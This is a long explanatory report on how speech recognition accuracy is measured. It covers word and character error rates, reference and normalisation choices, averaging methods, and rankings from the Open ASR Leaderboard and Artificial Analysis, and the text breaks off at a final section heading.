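# Speech recognition accuracy: what average error rates show and hide across services, speakers and languages

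## What does a speech recognition accuracy figure measure?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. Vendors such as Google, Microsoft and AssemblyAI run much of it as a service, and their customers send audio over the internet and get text back. Other people download a model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, and run it themselves. Both kinds of software are commonly called "systems".

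*Measure and improve speech accuracy*, Google Cloud's help page for its own service, lists subtitles, virtual assistants, phone menus and dictation as uses for transcribed text. Call centres, clinics and meeting software use it too. Sometimes a person reads the transcript and can correct it, but an automated phone agent acts on the text without anyone checking it. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people may depend entirely on the transcript to follow a lecture.

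Vendors often summarize transcript quality as one percentage. In *How accurate is speech-to-text in 2026?*, an article on AssemblyAI's website, Foster (2026) puts the best models at about 95–98% word accuracy on clean audio.

### Word error rate

Behind nearly every such percentage stands the word error rate (WER). A person first writes down what the speaker said, which gives the reference transcript. Scoring software then compares the system's output with the reference and counts three sorts of error: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (a word that the reference lacks). With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

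$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a clinic leaves the message "the nurse will call you back on Monday", and a system transcribes it as "the nurse will call back on a Sunday".

| Reference | the | nurse | will | call | you | back | on | – | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | nurse | will | call | – | back | on | a | Sunday |
| Error | | | | | deletion | | | insertion | substitution |

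That makes three errors over eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%. The error count depends on how the two texts are aligned. Both have eight words, and comparing them position by position would find four errors, so scoring software looks for the alignment with the fewest edits. The usual program is sclite, a free script from the US standards institute NIST, according to the chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* in Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook.

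The stray "a" and the wrong word "Sunday" in the example each count as one error, though the "a" is harmless and "Sunday" leaves the patient waiting by the phone on the wrong day. Jurafsky and Martin note that most researchers would like a measure that gives more weight to the words that matter, but nobody has found one that works for every use.

"Accuracy" is normally 100% minus the WER, so "95% accurate" means a WER of 5%, or about five errors for every hundred words spoken. Foster describes this as 95% of the words being right, which is close enough as long as insertions are rare. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a paper on testing software that cleans up noisy speech, gives the exact formula as (C − I) / N, where C is the number of correct words. Every inserted word therefore lowers the figure, even if the system got all the reference words right.

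A system's accuracy figure can be much lower than the share of words it gets right. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed one reader's English dictations to eleven systems in October and early November 2026. On the 73 messages from a quiet room, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime, at its default settings, got about 95% of the reference words right. Its accuracy by the usual formula was 87%, because it also wrote about eight extra words for every hundred in the reference.

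Insertions are also why WER can exceed 100%. The denominator counts only the reference words, but a system can add any number of words. If the speaker says "yes" and the output reads "yes that is right", the WER is three over one, or 300%, and the "accuracy" is minus 200%. Systems do sometimes add words like this. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), which tested ten commercial services and Whisper on university lectures, had to switch off one Whisper setting because the model was producing text that nobody had spoken and its transcripts were too long.

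The threshold for a good WER is a matter of convention. Microsoft's *Test accuracy of a custom speech model*, a guide for customers who adapt Microsoft's models to their own audio, calls 5–10% good and ready to use, 20% acceptable and 30% or more poor. Foster is stricter and expects heavy correction above 15%.

### The reference transcript

A word error rate (WER) measures how much a system's transcript differs from a reference transcript written by people, who had to decide what a correct transcript looks like. They also make mistakes, and when the reference has a word wrong, any system that got it right is marked as making an error. Google Cloud acknowledges that there is no single agreed format for references, and gives customers its own rules for writing them, including spelling out numbers below ten and using digits above, as in "four cats and 12 hats".

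The largest decision is whether the reference transcript keeps the stutters, fillers, repeats and false starts of ordinary speech. A verbatim reference keeps them, and a clean one leaves them out. If a speaker says "I I think um we should we could leave at six", the verbatim reference has eleven words and the clean one, "I think we could leave at six", has seven. A system that correctly writes down everything said has an error rate of 0% against the verbatim reference and 57% against the clean one, with four insertions over seven words. A system that also recognizes every word correctly but tidies up perfectly has an error rate of 0% against the clean reference and 36% against the verbatim one.

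Which reference is right depends on the use. US rules require verbatim captions for recorded programmes, and most deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers prefer them. Someone dictating an email wants the false starts gone. Mansoor and colleagues scored the same transcripts both ways, once against the script that the reader meant to send and once against a record of what the reader actually said. The two texts differed in 85 of the 106 messages, though by only 4.2% of the words. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and the ElevenLabs system each offer a setting that strips out fillers and repeats, and the results for the quiet room, in WER, were these:

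| System and setting | Against the script (clean) | Against the speech (verbatim) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean-up on | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up on | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini's clean-up setting appears much more accurate than its default when scored against the script, but the default is slightly ahead when both are scored against a verbatim record of the speech, by a margin too small to mean much. The choice of reference moved the default scores by three or four points, about as much as separates many of the systems on this test. It doesn't explain every error, because most of the extra words ElevenLabs wrote at its default setting are not in the verbatim record either, so the person reading the script never said them.

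Some testers now publish error rates against both verbatim and clean references. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) gives an error rate for each, and AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded speech recognition, measured against the field* (2026), the vendor's comparison of its own models with competitors', has a separate table for each. In AssemblyAI's tables, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, run in September 2026, ranked fifth of fifteen systems on the clean sets, with an average WER of 5.5%, and last of the twelve systems with complete results on the verbatim sets, with 13.1%. The two tables also use different recordings, so reference style can explain only part of the gap.

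A test that averages over several public collections may mix the two styles without making this obvious. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. Some of its test sets, such as recordings of meetings, keep disfluencies in the reference, while the audiobook sets have none. The leaderboard deletes fillers like "um" from both the reference and the system's transcript before scoring, but this doesn't remove repeats and false starts.

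### Normalisation

Deleting fillers is one example of normalisation. Normalisation rules remove differences of spelling, case, punctuation and number format before scoring, so that a system does not lose points for writing the right words in another form. They typically treat "Mr" and "Mister" as equivalent, as well as "1,600" and "one thousand six hundred", and "colour" and "color".

Suppose the reference is "Mister Hill ordered one thousand six hundred colour prints", which is nine words, and the output is "Mr Hill ordered 1,600 color prints". Scored as written, the output has six errors: "Mr", "color", and one substitution plus three deletions for the number. The WER is 67%. With a rule that turns number words into digits, the reference has six words and the output has two errors, so the WER is 33%. Adding rules for titles and American spelling brings the WER to zero.

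The rules also change how much a real mistake adds to the error rate. If the system had written "Hall" for "Hill", that error would add 17 percentage points with numbers in digits (one word in six) and 11 with numbers spelled out (one in nine).

The effect is smaller on real recordings but still large. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports an average WER of 21.8% for the raw transcripts that its eleven systems produced in June 2023. Ignoring capitals and punctuation reduced this to 11.3%. A fuller set of rules for contractions, spelling and numbers reduced it to 10.2%, so more than half of the original "errors" were differences in how the words were written.

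Most testers start from the normalisation code that OpenAI released with Whisper, but that code can mark a perfect transcript as wrong. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) collected examples in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*. If the reference reads "It's twelve twenty-five" and the system writes "It's 12:25", the code turns the first into "it is 1225" and the second into "it is 12 25", which makes two errors in three words. In another example, the spoken numbers are "Thousand, million, two, thousand, two". The code fuses the reference into 3002 but leaves the system's digits separate, giving a WER of 500%.

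Such strings are rare in most audio. The problem is more serious in languages other than English, for which the Whisper code lowercases text and strips punctuation but leaves numbers alone. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on Polish speeches from the European Parliament twice, once normally and once with a prompt that led it to spell numbers out. Against references with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a lower WER, at 7.5% against 7.9%. Once they had converted the numbers on both sides to digits, the plain version did better, at 7.0% against 7.2%. On a set of speeches from the Polish parliament, the same conversion cut plain Whisper's WER by two percentage points, which is more than the gap between systems in many published rankings.

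Normalisation seems to distort rankings less in English, where the rules are better. Mansoor and colleagues scored numbers as written, because that is how a dictation user sees them, and then rescored everything with Whisper's normaliser. Every system's WER on the quiet recordings fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points, but the systems' order hardly changed. So a normalised score may be good enough for choosing between English systems while still understating the work left for the user. When Mansoor and colleagues also counted wrong capitals and punctuation, error rates on those recordings ranged from 8.8% to 22.8%. Microsoft offers its customers a similar second measure, the token error rate, which includes punctuation, capitals and number format.

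Scoring rules also change. In *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that does not sell speech recognition, lists its additions to the Whisper code, such as accepting "Mateo" for "Matteo" and "7pm" for "7:00pm". The firm revised its rules in February, April and May 2026, so a score from March and one from June may differ even if the transcripts are identical.

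### Character error rate

Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so it is not obvious what to count as a word. For such languages testers use the character error rate (CER), which divides the number of substituted, deleted and inserted characters by the number of characters in the reference, just as WER does with words. AssemblyAI, for instance, scores Japanese and Chinese by CER and seven other languages by WER, then averages all nine into one "multilingual" figure.

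CER is usually lower than WER on the same text, because a word with one wrong letter still has most of its letters right. If "send the requests today" becomes "send the request today", the WER is 25% (one word in four) and the CER is 5% (one letter in twenty, excluding spaces). Across the 2023 lecture recordings, the average CER was 5.1% and the average WER was 10.2%. A CER of 6% for Mandarin therefore does not show that a system handles Mandarin better than a language where its WER is 8%.

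Word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) can be informative together even for languages that put spaces between words. In the dictation study, Zoom's system had a WER of 34.6% on twenty Hindi clips but a CER of 16.3%. Many of its wrong words were off by a few characters, such as a vowel sign.

WER is a poor way to compare accuracy even between languages that both use it, partly because languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. Kacprzak and Fraś count one word for the year 1984 in German, three in English and six in French. A system that misses the year entirely makes one error in German and six in French.

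### What lies behind the figure

A figure of "95% accurate" doesn't show any of this on its own. It also leaves out which recordings and settings the tester used, who was speaking and in what language, when the test took place, and how the tester averaged the results.

The result of a comparison can change with the recordings alone. In the dictation study, Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal WERs on quiet English, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When the same reader whispered, Zoom's WER was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%. There were only sixteen whispered messages, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but a buyer who saw only the quiet English results would not have known about it. The study had only one reader, so it doesn't show how accurately either system transcribes other voices. The lecture test had more speakers, but it deliberately excluded strong accents,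 and its English results were better than its German ones.

Error rates also depend on settings other than the handling of fillers. The services in the lecture test made more errors on English when they transcribed the audio as a live stream (10.9%) than when they received the whole file at once (9.4%). A vendor's main published figure may come from whole-file transcription even when the customer needs live captions.

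The date of an accuracy figure matters because a vendor can change the model behind a service. AssemblyAI will move customers who have not chosen a model from Universal-3.5 Pro to its successor, AssemblyAI-STT-3.7, on 8 December 2026. In the vendor's own tests, the new model has a lower average WER on verbatim references (6.5% against 8.0%) but not on clean ones (5.2% against 5.0%). Whether the change improves accuracy for those customers depends on which kind of transcript they want.

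## How can a good average hide bad results?

Testers who report a single word error rate for a whole collection of recordings nearly always pool the results, by adding up the errors in all the recordings and dividing by the total number of reference words. The documentation of Evaluatio, a software package for scoring transcripts, gives this as the standard definition in speech recognition.

A pooled error rate is a weighted mean. Divide the speakers into groups, by accent for example, and let group *g* speak N<sub>g</sub> of the N reference words. If a system makes E<sub>g</sub> errors on that group's words, then

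$$\text{WER}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_g E_g}{N} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} \times \text{WER}_g$$

The average weights each group by its share of the words. The main alternative is the equal-weight average, or macro-average, which is the sum of the groups' error rates divided by the number of groups.

Here is an invented example with two services and two groups of speakers:

| | Share of words | Service A | Service B |
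|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 5% | 6% |
| Group 2 | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| **Pooled average** | | **6.25%** | **6.40%** |
| **Equal-weight average** | | **17.5%** | **10%** |

Service A has a lower pooled error rate than service B but a much higher equal-weight average. A's error rate is one percentage point lower for group 1 and sixteen points higher for group 2, but group 1 speaks nineteen times as many words, which is just enough to put A ahead in the pooled average. If group 2 spoke 6% of the words, B would have the lower pooled rate, at 6.48% to A's 6.50%. A buyer who saw only the pooled figures would pick A without knowing that it gets nearly one word in three wrong for group 2.

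Real collections can be more lopsided than this. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested how well systems released between 2021 and 2025 handled minority accents of English. They point out that English in fifteen European accents makes up only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours (about 1.6%) of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. In their own tests, on other recordings, the WER for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of systems to the next. A 65-point rise across all 29 hours would add only about one point to the pooled figure for VoxPopuli, and a change in the normalisation rules can add as much.

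Pooled figures mislead even more when vendors test on different mixes of speakers. Suppose service C has error rates of 7% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, so it is worse than B for both groups. If C's vendor tests on the 95-to-5 mix and B's vendor tests on equal amounts of speech from each group, C's average error rate is 7.65% and B's is 10%. The worse service then has the better average, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

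Weighting groups equally keeps a small group's results from being swamped by a larger group's, but the average then depends on how the tester defines the groups. If the tester splits group 1 into two halves with the same error rates, A's equal-weight average falls from 17.5% to 13.3%, though no transcript has changed. An equal-weight average can also hide differences between groups, since error rates of 2% and 18% have the same mean as two rates of 10%. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) therefore reports the gap between the best and worst accent groups alongside the equal-weight average. In its tests, OpenAI's Whisper models had the better average, while Seamless, a rival family of models, had the smaller gap.

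### Words, clips or speakers

The groups in the formula can be as small as a single clip. Suppose a 100-word clip has 5 errors and a 5-word clip has 3. Their error rates are 5% and 60%, and the mean of those rates is 32.5%. Pooling the clips gives 8 errors over 105 words, or 7.6%.

Pooling suits someone who corrects long transcripts, because a wrong word takes about the same effort to fix wherever it falls. The mean of the clips' error rates better suits an automated phone agent. The five-word clip might be a caller's entire request ("please cancel my Friday appointment"), and three errors would ruin it.

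In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculated both averages on real recordings. In October 2023 they ran six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a control group. The mean of the clips' error rates was 4 to 9 points higher than the pooled rate, which can happen only if shorter clips tend to have higher error rates.

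The choice of unit also changes how much each group counts. People with aphasia made up 60% of the speakers in that study and supplied 70% of the clips, but they spoke only about 39% of the words because their clips averaged 27 words against the control group's 100. A single error rate pooled across all the interviews would therefore give more weight to the control group, for whom the services work better. For Microsoft's service, the pooled rate would be about 12%, compared with 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for those without. When Mei and colleagues reported the groups separately, error rates were 6 to 12 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia, and the method of averaging within each group made little difference.

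### What the public leaderboards average

The Open ASR Leaderboard calculates its average in two steps. Hugging Face's standard WER code pools the errors within each test set. The leaderboard's scoring script then takes an equal-weight average of the test sets' error rates, using eight sets for the main English ranking.

The eight sets count equally towards the average but differ greatly in size. According to Srivastav and colleagues, SPGISpeech has 100 hours of financial meetings, while the TED talk set has three hours of audio, so an hour of TED talks counts 33 times as much as an hour of financial meetings. Two of the sets come from the same audiobook collection, LibriSpeech, which gives audiobooks a quarter of the weight. The published average therefore reflects a mix of one quarter audiobooks, one eighth TED talks, one eighth parliamentary speeches and so on, which probably matches few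 users' recordings. Pooling all the audio would be no more realistic, because SPGISpeech, the longest set, would have 58% of the weight.

Artificial Analysis weights its index toward voice agents. Half of the index comes from its own recordings of people reading the kind of thing they might say to one, a quarter from company earnings calls and a quarter from the European Parliament. These weights almost exactly match each set's share of the audio, so the index is close to a pooled average of all eight hours. Within each set, the firm weights clips by length so that many short ones do not bias the result. That is sensible for meetings and speeches but odd for voice agents, because callers often answer in a word or two. The index also has no clips shorter than five seconds, so it doesn't measure how well a system recognizes a brief reply such as "no". By contrast, there are only six earnings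 calls, and each has on average about a hundred times the weight of a clip from the Parliament.

### How a ranking changes when no system has changed

When Cohere (2026) announced its Transcribe model, it published the scores of nine systems on each of the leaderboard's eight test sets as of 26 March 2026. Its own model ranked first. The table shows how seven of the nine systems compare when those scores are weighted differently, once without AMI, a set of recorded meetings, and once with each set weighted by its length in hours. Ranks among all nine are in brackets.

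| System | Published average | Without AMI | Weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% (1) | 5.03% (4) | 5.01% (6) |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% (2) | 4.82% (1) | 4.30% (1) |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52% (3) | 5.10% (6) | 5.64% (8) |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% (4) | 4.98% (3) | 4.48% (2) |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.76% (5) | 5.07% (5) | 4.90% (4) |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% (6) | 4.97% (2) | 4.93% (5) |
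| Kyutai STT 2.6B | 6.40% (7) | 5.57% (7) | 4.84% (3) |

Cohere's lead depends on the meetings, where its WER was 8.15% and Zoom's was 10.03%. Weighting by hours favours Zoom because of the financial meetings, where Zoom's WER was 1.59% and Cohere's was 3.08%. Even counting the two LibriSpeech sets as one would tie Cohere and Zoom at 5.94%.

Artificial Analysis did drop a version of AMI from its index in February 2026. According to *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the firm removed it because correcting the many errors in that version's reference transcripts would have required a lot of judgement calls. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which gains most from leaving AMI out in the table above, led the revised index. That index also differs from the leaderboard in its other recordings, weights and scoring rules, so dropping AMI is at most part of the reason Scribe v2 led.

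The Open ASR Leaderboard once included Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Vaibhav Srivastav, first author of the leaderboard paper, proposed removing it from the average because each new edition reshuffled the recordings between the training and test sets. A model trained on a later edition could have already learned from the test clips. Srivastav recalculated the scores with and without Common Voice, and the other maintainers who replied agreed to drop it.

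Since May 2026, visitors to the Open ASR Leaderboard have been able to choose which test sets count toward the ranking, including new private ones. A column shows how far each system moves from its default rank. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains the feature and repeats the maintainers' view that no single model is best for every purpose.

Rankings of language models have the same weakness. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that averages six tests, two of which rank the models almost identically. Removing one of those two dropped the top model to fourth place, though the overall order barely changed. The top model also changed in 38% of trials with random weights, and in 12% with weights close to equal. The choice of tests mattered more than their weights.

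Changing the weights in an average can reverse the order of two systems only if each has a lower error rate than the other on at least one test set. Zoom's system beat OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 on all eight sets in Cohere's table, so no choice of weights would put Whisper ahead. Cohere's system beat Whisper on seven of the eight, but Whisper was very slightly better on financial meetings, so it would rank ahead of Cohere for a buyer who transcribes only those.

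### Useless transcripts behind a good mean

Even a well-chosen average doesn't show how errors are spread across clips. Suppose two systems each transcribe 100 voicemail messages of 50 words. One makes three errors in every message. The other transcribes 94 messages perfectly and gets every word wrong in the remaining six. Both make 300 errors in 5,000 words, a WER of 6%. Because the messages are all the same length, the mean of the per-message WERs is also 6% for both systems.

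With the first system, a reader can probably work out most of the messages but can't fully trust any of the transcripts. The second system transcribes nearly all the messages perfectly, but six of its transcripts are useless. Which system is worse depends on whether anyone would notice those six. A person who sees gibberish can play the recording, but software may act on the transcript anyway.

Real error rates are often lopsided too. According to Evaluatio's documentation, they rarely follow the bell curve of a normal distribution, so it is unsafe to assume that most clips lie near the mean. Sometimes the bad clips have an obvious cause. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which presents a new test of voice software, gives an example in which error rates were about four times as high for speech over noise as for speech over music. If the rates were 5% with music and 20% with noise, averaging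 them would give 12.5%, which is too high for music and too low for noise.

An average can also hide invented text. Mei and colleagues single out hallucinations, phrases that a system makes up entirely, because WER counts them only as extra words. A made-up ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word medical consultation adds only one percentage point to the WER, but it could mislead the patient's doctor. An evaluation can count such failures separately, for instance by reporting the share of clips above some error rate.

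### When the average is the right figure

Sometimes a buyer does want the pooled average. Suppose a publisher has a million words of recorded interviews to transcribe, with the same 95-to-5 mix of speakers as in the invented example, and pays editors to correct every mistake. Service A would leave 62,500 errors and service B 64,000. If each correction takes about the same time, A's transcripts would cost less to correct, as its lower pooled average suggests.

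An average error rate can be enough for a publisher transcribing its own recordings if the test has the same mix of speech, every error matters about equally, and the publisher bears the consequences of them all. Live captions for a public meeting fail the last condition even if the test matches the mix of speakers perfectly. For people who rely on the captions, accuracy for one speaker doesn't make up for missing most of what another said. For the same reason, an organisation that has to serve everyone who calls should look at each group's error rate, however few calls the group makes.

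Group rates are useful even to the publisher. If it knows who is speaking in each interview, it can send group 1's recordings to A and group 2's to B, for an overall error rate of 5.45%, lower than with either service alone.

The mix of speakers can also change after the purchase. In the example, A has the lower pooled error rate only while group 2 speaks less than about 5.9% of the words. A company that chose A based on the average from last year's calls and then opened an office where most customers belong to group 2 would have the wrong service, and that average would not reveal the problem.

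## How much do services differ when outsiders test them?

Hugging Face, which runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis both publish rankings of speech recognition systems, and neither sells a speech recognition service of its own. Both rank systems by average word error rate (WER), and in both rankings less than one percentage point separates the top ten. The same system's error rate can change by several points when it is tested on different recordings. Among the leading services, the recordings therefore tend to affect the error rate more than the choice of service does.

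### The Open ASR Leaderboard

On 27 March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, 74 of them open models that anyone can download. Hugging Face runs the open models on its own Nvidia hardware and tests commercial services by sending audio to the vendor's programming interface, as a customer would. Srivastav and colleagues list seven such vendors: AssemblyAI, Aqua Voice, Google, ElevenLabs, Rev AI, Speechmatics and Zoom. Amazon, Deepgram and Microsoft's Azure service are missing, so the leaderboard can't help a buyer choose among those three.

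Anyone who wants to add a system submits the scripts for running it and their own scores, and Hugging Face reruns the scripts before publishing a result. The main English ranking uses the eight test sets described in the previous section, cut into clips of at most 30 seconds. All transcripts go through a normaliser closely modelled on Whisper's.

The leaderboard has ties to companies whose systems it ranks. Three of its paper's nine authors work at Nvidia, which has 18 of the 86 systems, more than any other organisation. Two others worked on the paper at Hugging Face, which has five models in the ranking, and have since moved to Mistral and OpenAI, which also have models there. When the paper first came out in 2025, Nvidia's Canary Qwen 2.5B ranked first with a WER of 5.63%, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*. By March 2026 it had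 fallen to fourth with the same score. The scripts and main test sets are public, so an outsider who suspects favouritism can rerun the test.

The table shows eight systems that Srivastav and colleagues tested on both short clips and long recordings, as of March 2026.

| System | Type | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | open | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | open | 5.63% | 11.2% |
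| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | commercial | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | commercial | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | open | 6.32% | 10.7% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | commercial | 6.91% | 8.80% |
| Rev AI Fusion | commercial | 7.12% | 9.54% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | open | 7.44% | 11.2% |

On short clips, the ten best systems had error rates between 5.42% and 6.05%, a spread of 0.63 percentage points. The six commercial services in the published results ranged from 5.47% (Zoom) to 7.12% (Rev AI), a spread of 1.65 points.

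### Long recordings

The long-recording ranking uses whole files instead of short clips. The files come from two collections of earnings calls, a set of TED talks, and CORAAL, which has 159 hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Error rates for the commercial services ranged from 7.32% for ElevenLabs to 13.0% for Google's Chirp, an older model than the Chirp v2 used in the short-clip ranking. The four services other than Google's were within 2.2 points of one another.

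The ranking also changes with the length of the recording. Rev AI is 1.7 points behind Cohere on short clips but slightly ahead on long recordings. Canary Qwen beats Whisper Large v3 by nearly two points on short clips but ties with it on long ones. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why commercial services do better on long files. They suggest that vendors may have tuned their systems for particular kinds of recording, and that systems differ in how they split long audio and handle the repeats and false starts of unscripted speech.

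The long-recording averages also depend heavily on which files are in the test. In November 2025 Srivastav and colleagues reported average error rates of 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 and 6.68% for Nvidia's Parakeet CTC 1.1B. Four months later the same models' averages were 11.2% and 12.9%. In between, the leaderboard had grown from 11 test sets to 12, probably by adding CORAAL. If that was the only change, and the long-recording average went from three equally weighted sets to four, the error rate on CORAAL would be about 25% for Whisper and about 32% for Parakeet.

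### The leaderboard since March

Hugging Face has since changed the main English test as well. By August 2026, the model card for Orze, a system that combines three open models, gave scores on corrected versions of several test sets and left out the TED talks. Later that year, Hugging Face added recordings of Egyptian and Nigerian English, announced on 6 November (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*), and workplace recordings on 2 December.

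Cohere released a successor to its Transcribe model in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard*, reports a WER of 4.39%, which puts it first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial services. Faisal gives 6.26% for the original Transcribe, which scored 5.42% in March. The March model is a fixed download, so the 0.84-point increase must come from changes to the test. That increase is larger than the gap between first and tenth place in March, so scores from March and December are not comparable.

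### An index weighted toward voice agents

Artificial Analysis asked people in 17 accent groups to read scripted requests aloud on their own devices, and these recordings make up half of its index. Nearly half of the readers used a laptop's built-in microphone, and about 70% of the recordings come from quiet rooms. The firm started with roughly 1,300 recordings and kept the 469 whose transcripts it could match to the audio.

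Artificial Analysis calls each vendor's service directly and scores each combination of model and host separately. Every model that accepts instructions gets the same one, a request for a verbatim transcript. The earnings calls last 14 to 22 minutes each, and the firm sends them whole if the service can take them. It cuts them, at pauses where it can, into pieces of about nine minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and a few others, and into 30-second pieces for three more models, including Canary Qwen. This makes the test slightly different for these models, which don't have to divide up a long file themselves but lose the context of the rest of the call.

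As of 24 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had 68 entries. A selection follows, with prices in US dollars per 1,000 minutes of audio and speeds in seconds of audio transcribed per second.

| Vendor and model | WER | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% | $2.82 | 20 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | $3.33 | 56 |
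| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | $1.67 | 342 |
| Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | 2.1% | $5.83 | 188 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | 2.5% | $3.50 | 109 |
| Reson8 Rumble-2 | 2.7% | $22.25 | 302 |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | $4.50 | 64 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4.1% | $6.00 | 35 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% | $16.00 | 31 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | $4.30 | 564 |
| Rev AI | 5.9% | $3.33 | 45 |
| Google Chirp | 31.2% | $16.00 | 14 |

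Error rates span 29.5 points from best to worst, but 65 of the 68 entries lie between 1.7% and 6.8%. The worst is Google's original Chirp, which gets nearly a third of the words wrong. It costs the same as Chirp 3, so a customer who never updated an old configuration would get about seven times as many errors without saving any money.

The top of this ranking changes quickly. In February 2026, error rates ranged from 2.3% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 to 6.1% for Rev AI, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. By November, Scribe v2 had improved slightly to 2.2% but was joint seventh. The measured error rate of an existing model can also change. On 22 September, StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR took first place with 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*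 (2026). Two months later it was joint eleventh with 2.5%, although the index version had not changed since May. It isn't clear whether StepFun changed its service or Artificial Analysis changed how it ran the model.

### Does the service or the recording matter more?

On the Open ASR Leaderboard, the recording affects error rates far more than the choice of service does. In the March scores that Cohere published, Zoom's error rates on the financial meetings and the AMI meetings differed by 8.4 points. All six commercial services in the main ranking were within 1.65 points of each other.

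Results on Artificial Analysis's index were more mixed. In February, Scribe v2's error rate was 1.6% on requests to voice agents, 1.8% on parliamentary speeches and 4.1% on earnings calls. That 2.5-point range was smaller than the 3.8-point gap between the best and worst services in the index. But only 0.9 points separated the top five, so a buyer choosing among them would again have seen a bigger difference between recordings than between services.

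The index probably understates how much the recording affects accuracy, because it leaves out some of the hardest recordings. In February, Artificial Analysis dropped a version of the AMI meetings recorded with a single distant microphone, and the index no longer includes audio recorded from across the room. Faisal mentions a separate leaderboard for such far-field audio, and Cohere says its new model leads it. For anyone buying transcription for conference rooms, that leaderboard is a better place to start than either main ranking.

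Faulty reference transcripts exaggerate the differences between recordings. When Artificial Analysis corrected the references, the average system's WER fell by 3.5 points on the parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. The effect varied by system, with WER on the speeches falling by 5.1 points for Whisper Large v3 but rising by 1.4 points for Google's Chirp 2.

Error rates vary widely between recordings even when the reference transcripts have been corrected. On the leaderboard's corrected sets, Orze's developers measured error rates of 1.02% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.24% on earnings calls and 6.93% on meetings. On 300 recordings from outside the leaderboard, by speakers from Australia, Britain and the United States, they measured 31%. The two helper models did even worse on those recordings when used alone, at 39% and 52%, so the high error rate probably has more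 to do with the recordings or their transcripts than with Orze itself.

### What can a ranking decide?

On 10,000 words of recordings like the leaderboard's, the system ranked first in March would make about 542 errors and the one ranked tenth about 605. Few readers would notice the difference, and as the previous section showed, reweighting the test sets can reorder systems this close together. Whisper Large v3 would make about 744 errors, 37% more than the leader. That is a better reason to leave it off a shortlist for short English clips than the gap between first and tenth is for excluding the tenth-ranked system.

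The leading services differ much more in price and speed than in accuracy. Fourteen entries on Artificial Analysis's list are within one point of the best, but their prices run from $1.51 to $22.25 per 1,000 minutes, and the fastest is about twenty times as fast as the slowest. Unless a test on the customer's own recordings shows a real difference in accuracy, it makes sense to choose among them on cost, delay and features.

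A ranking by WER can also favour the wrong system for a job that depends on exact details. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a set of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that software would need to get exactly right, such as email addresses, file paths and account numbers. Whisper Large v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had error rates near 10%. A language model judged whether each value could still be worked out from the transcript, and it passed 87.3% of Whisper's and 78.8% of Parakeet's, a difference of about 126 values. Parakeet was better by more than a point on the March average, so someone using that average to choose a model for a voice agent that takes down member numbers would have picked the one that loses more of these values.

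### One model, several hosts

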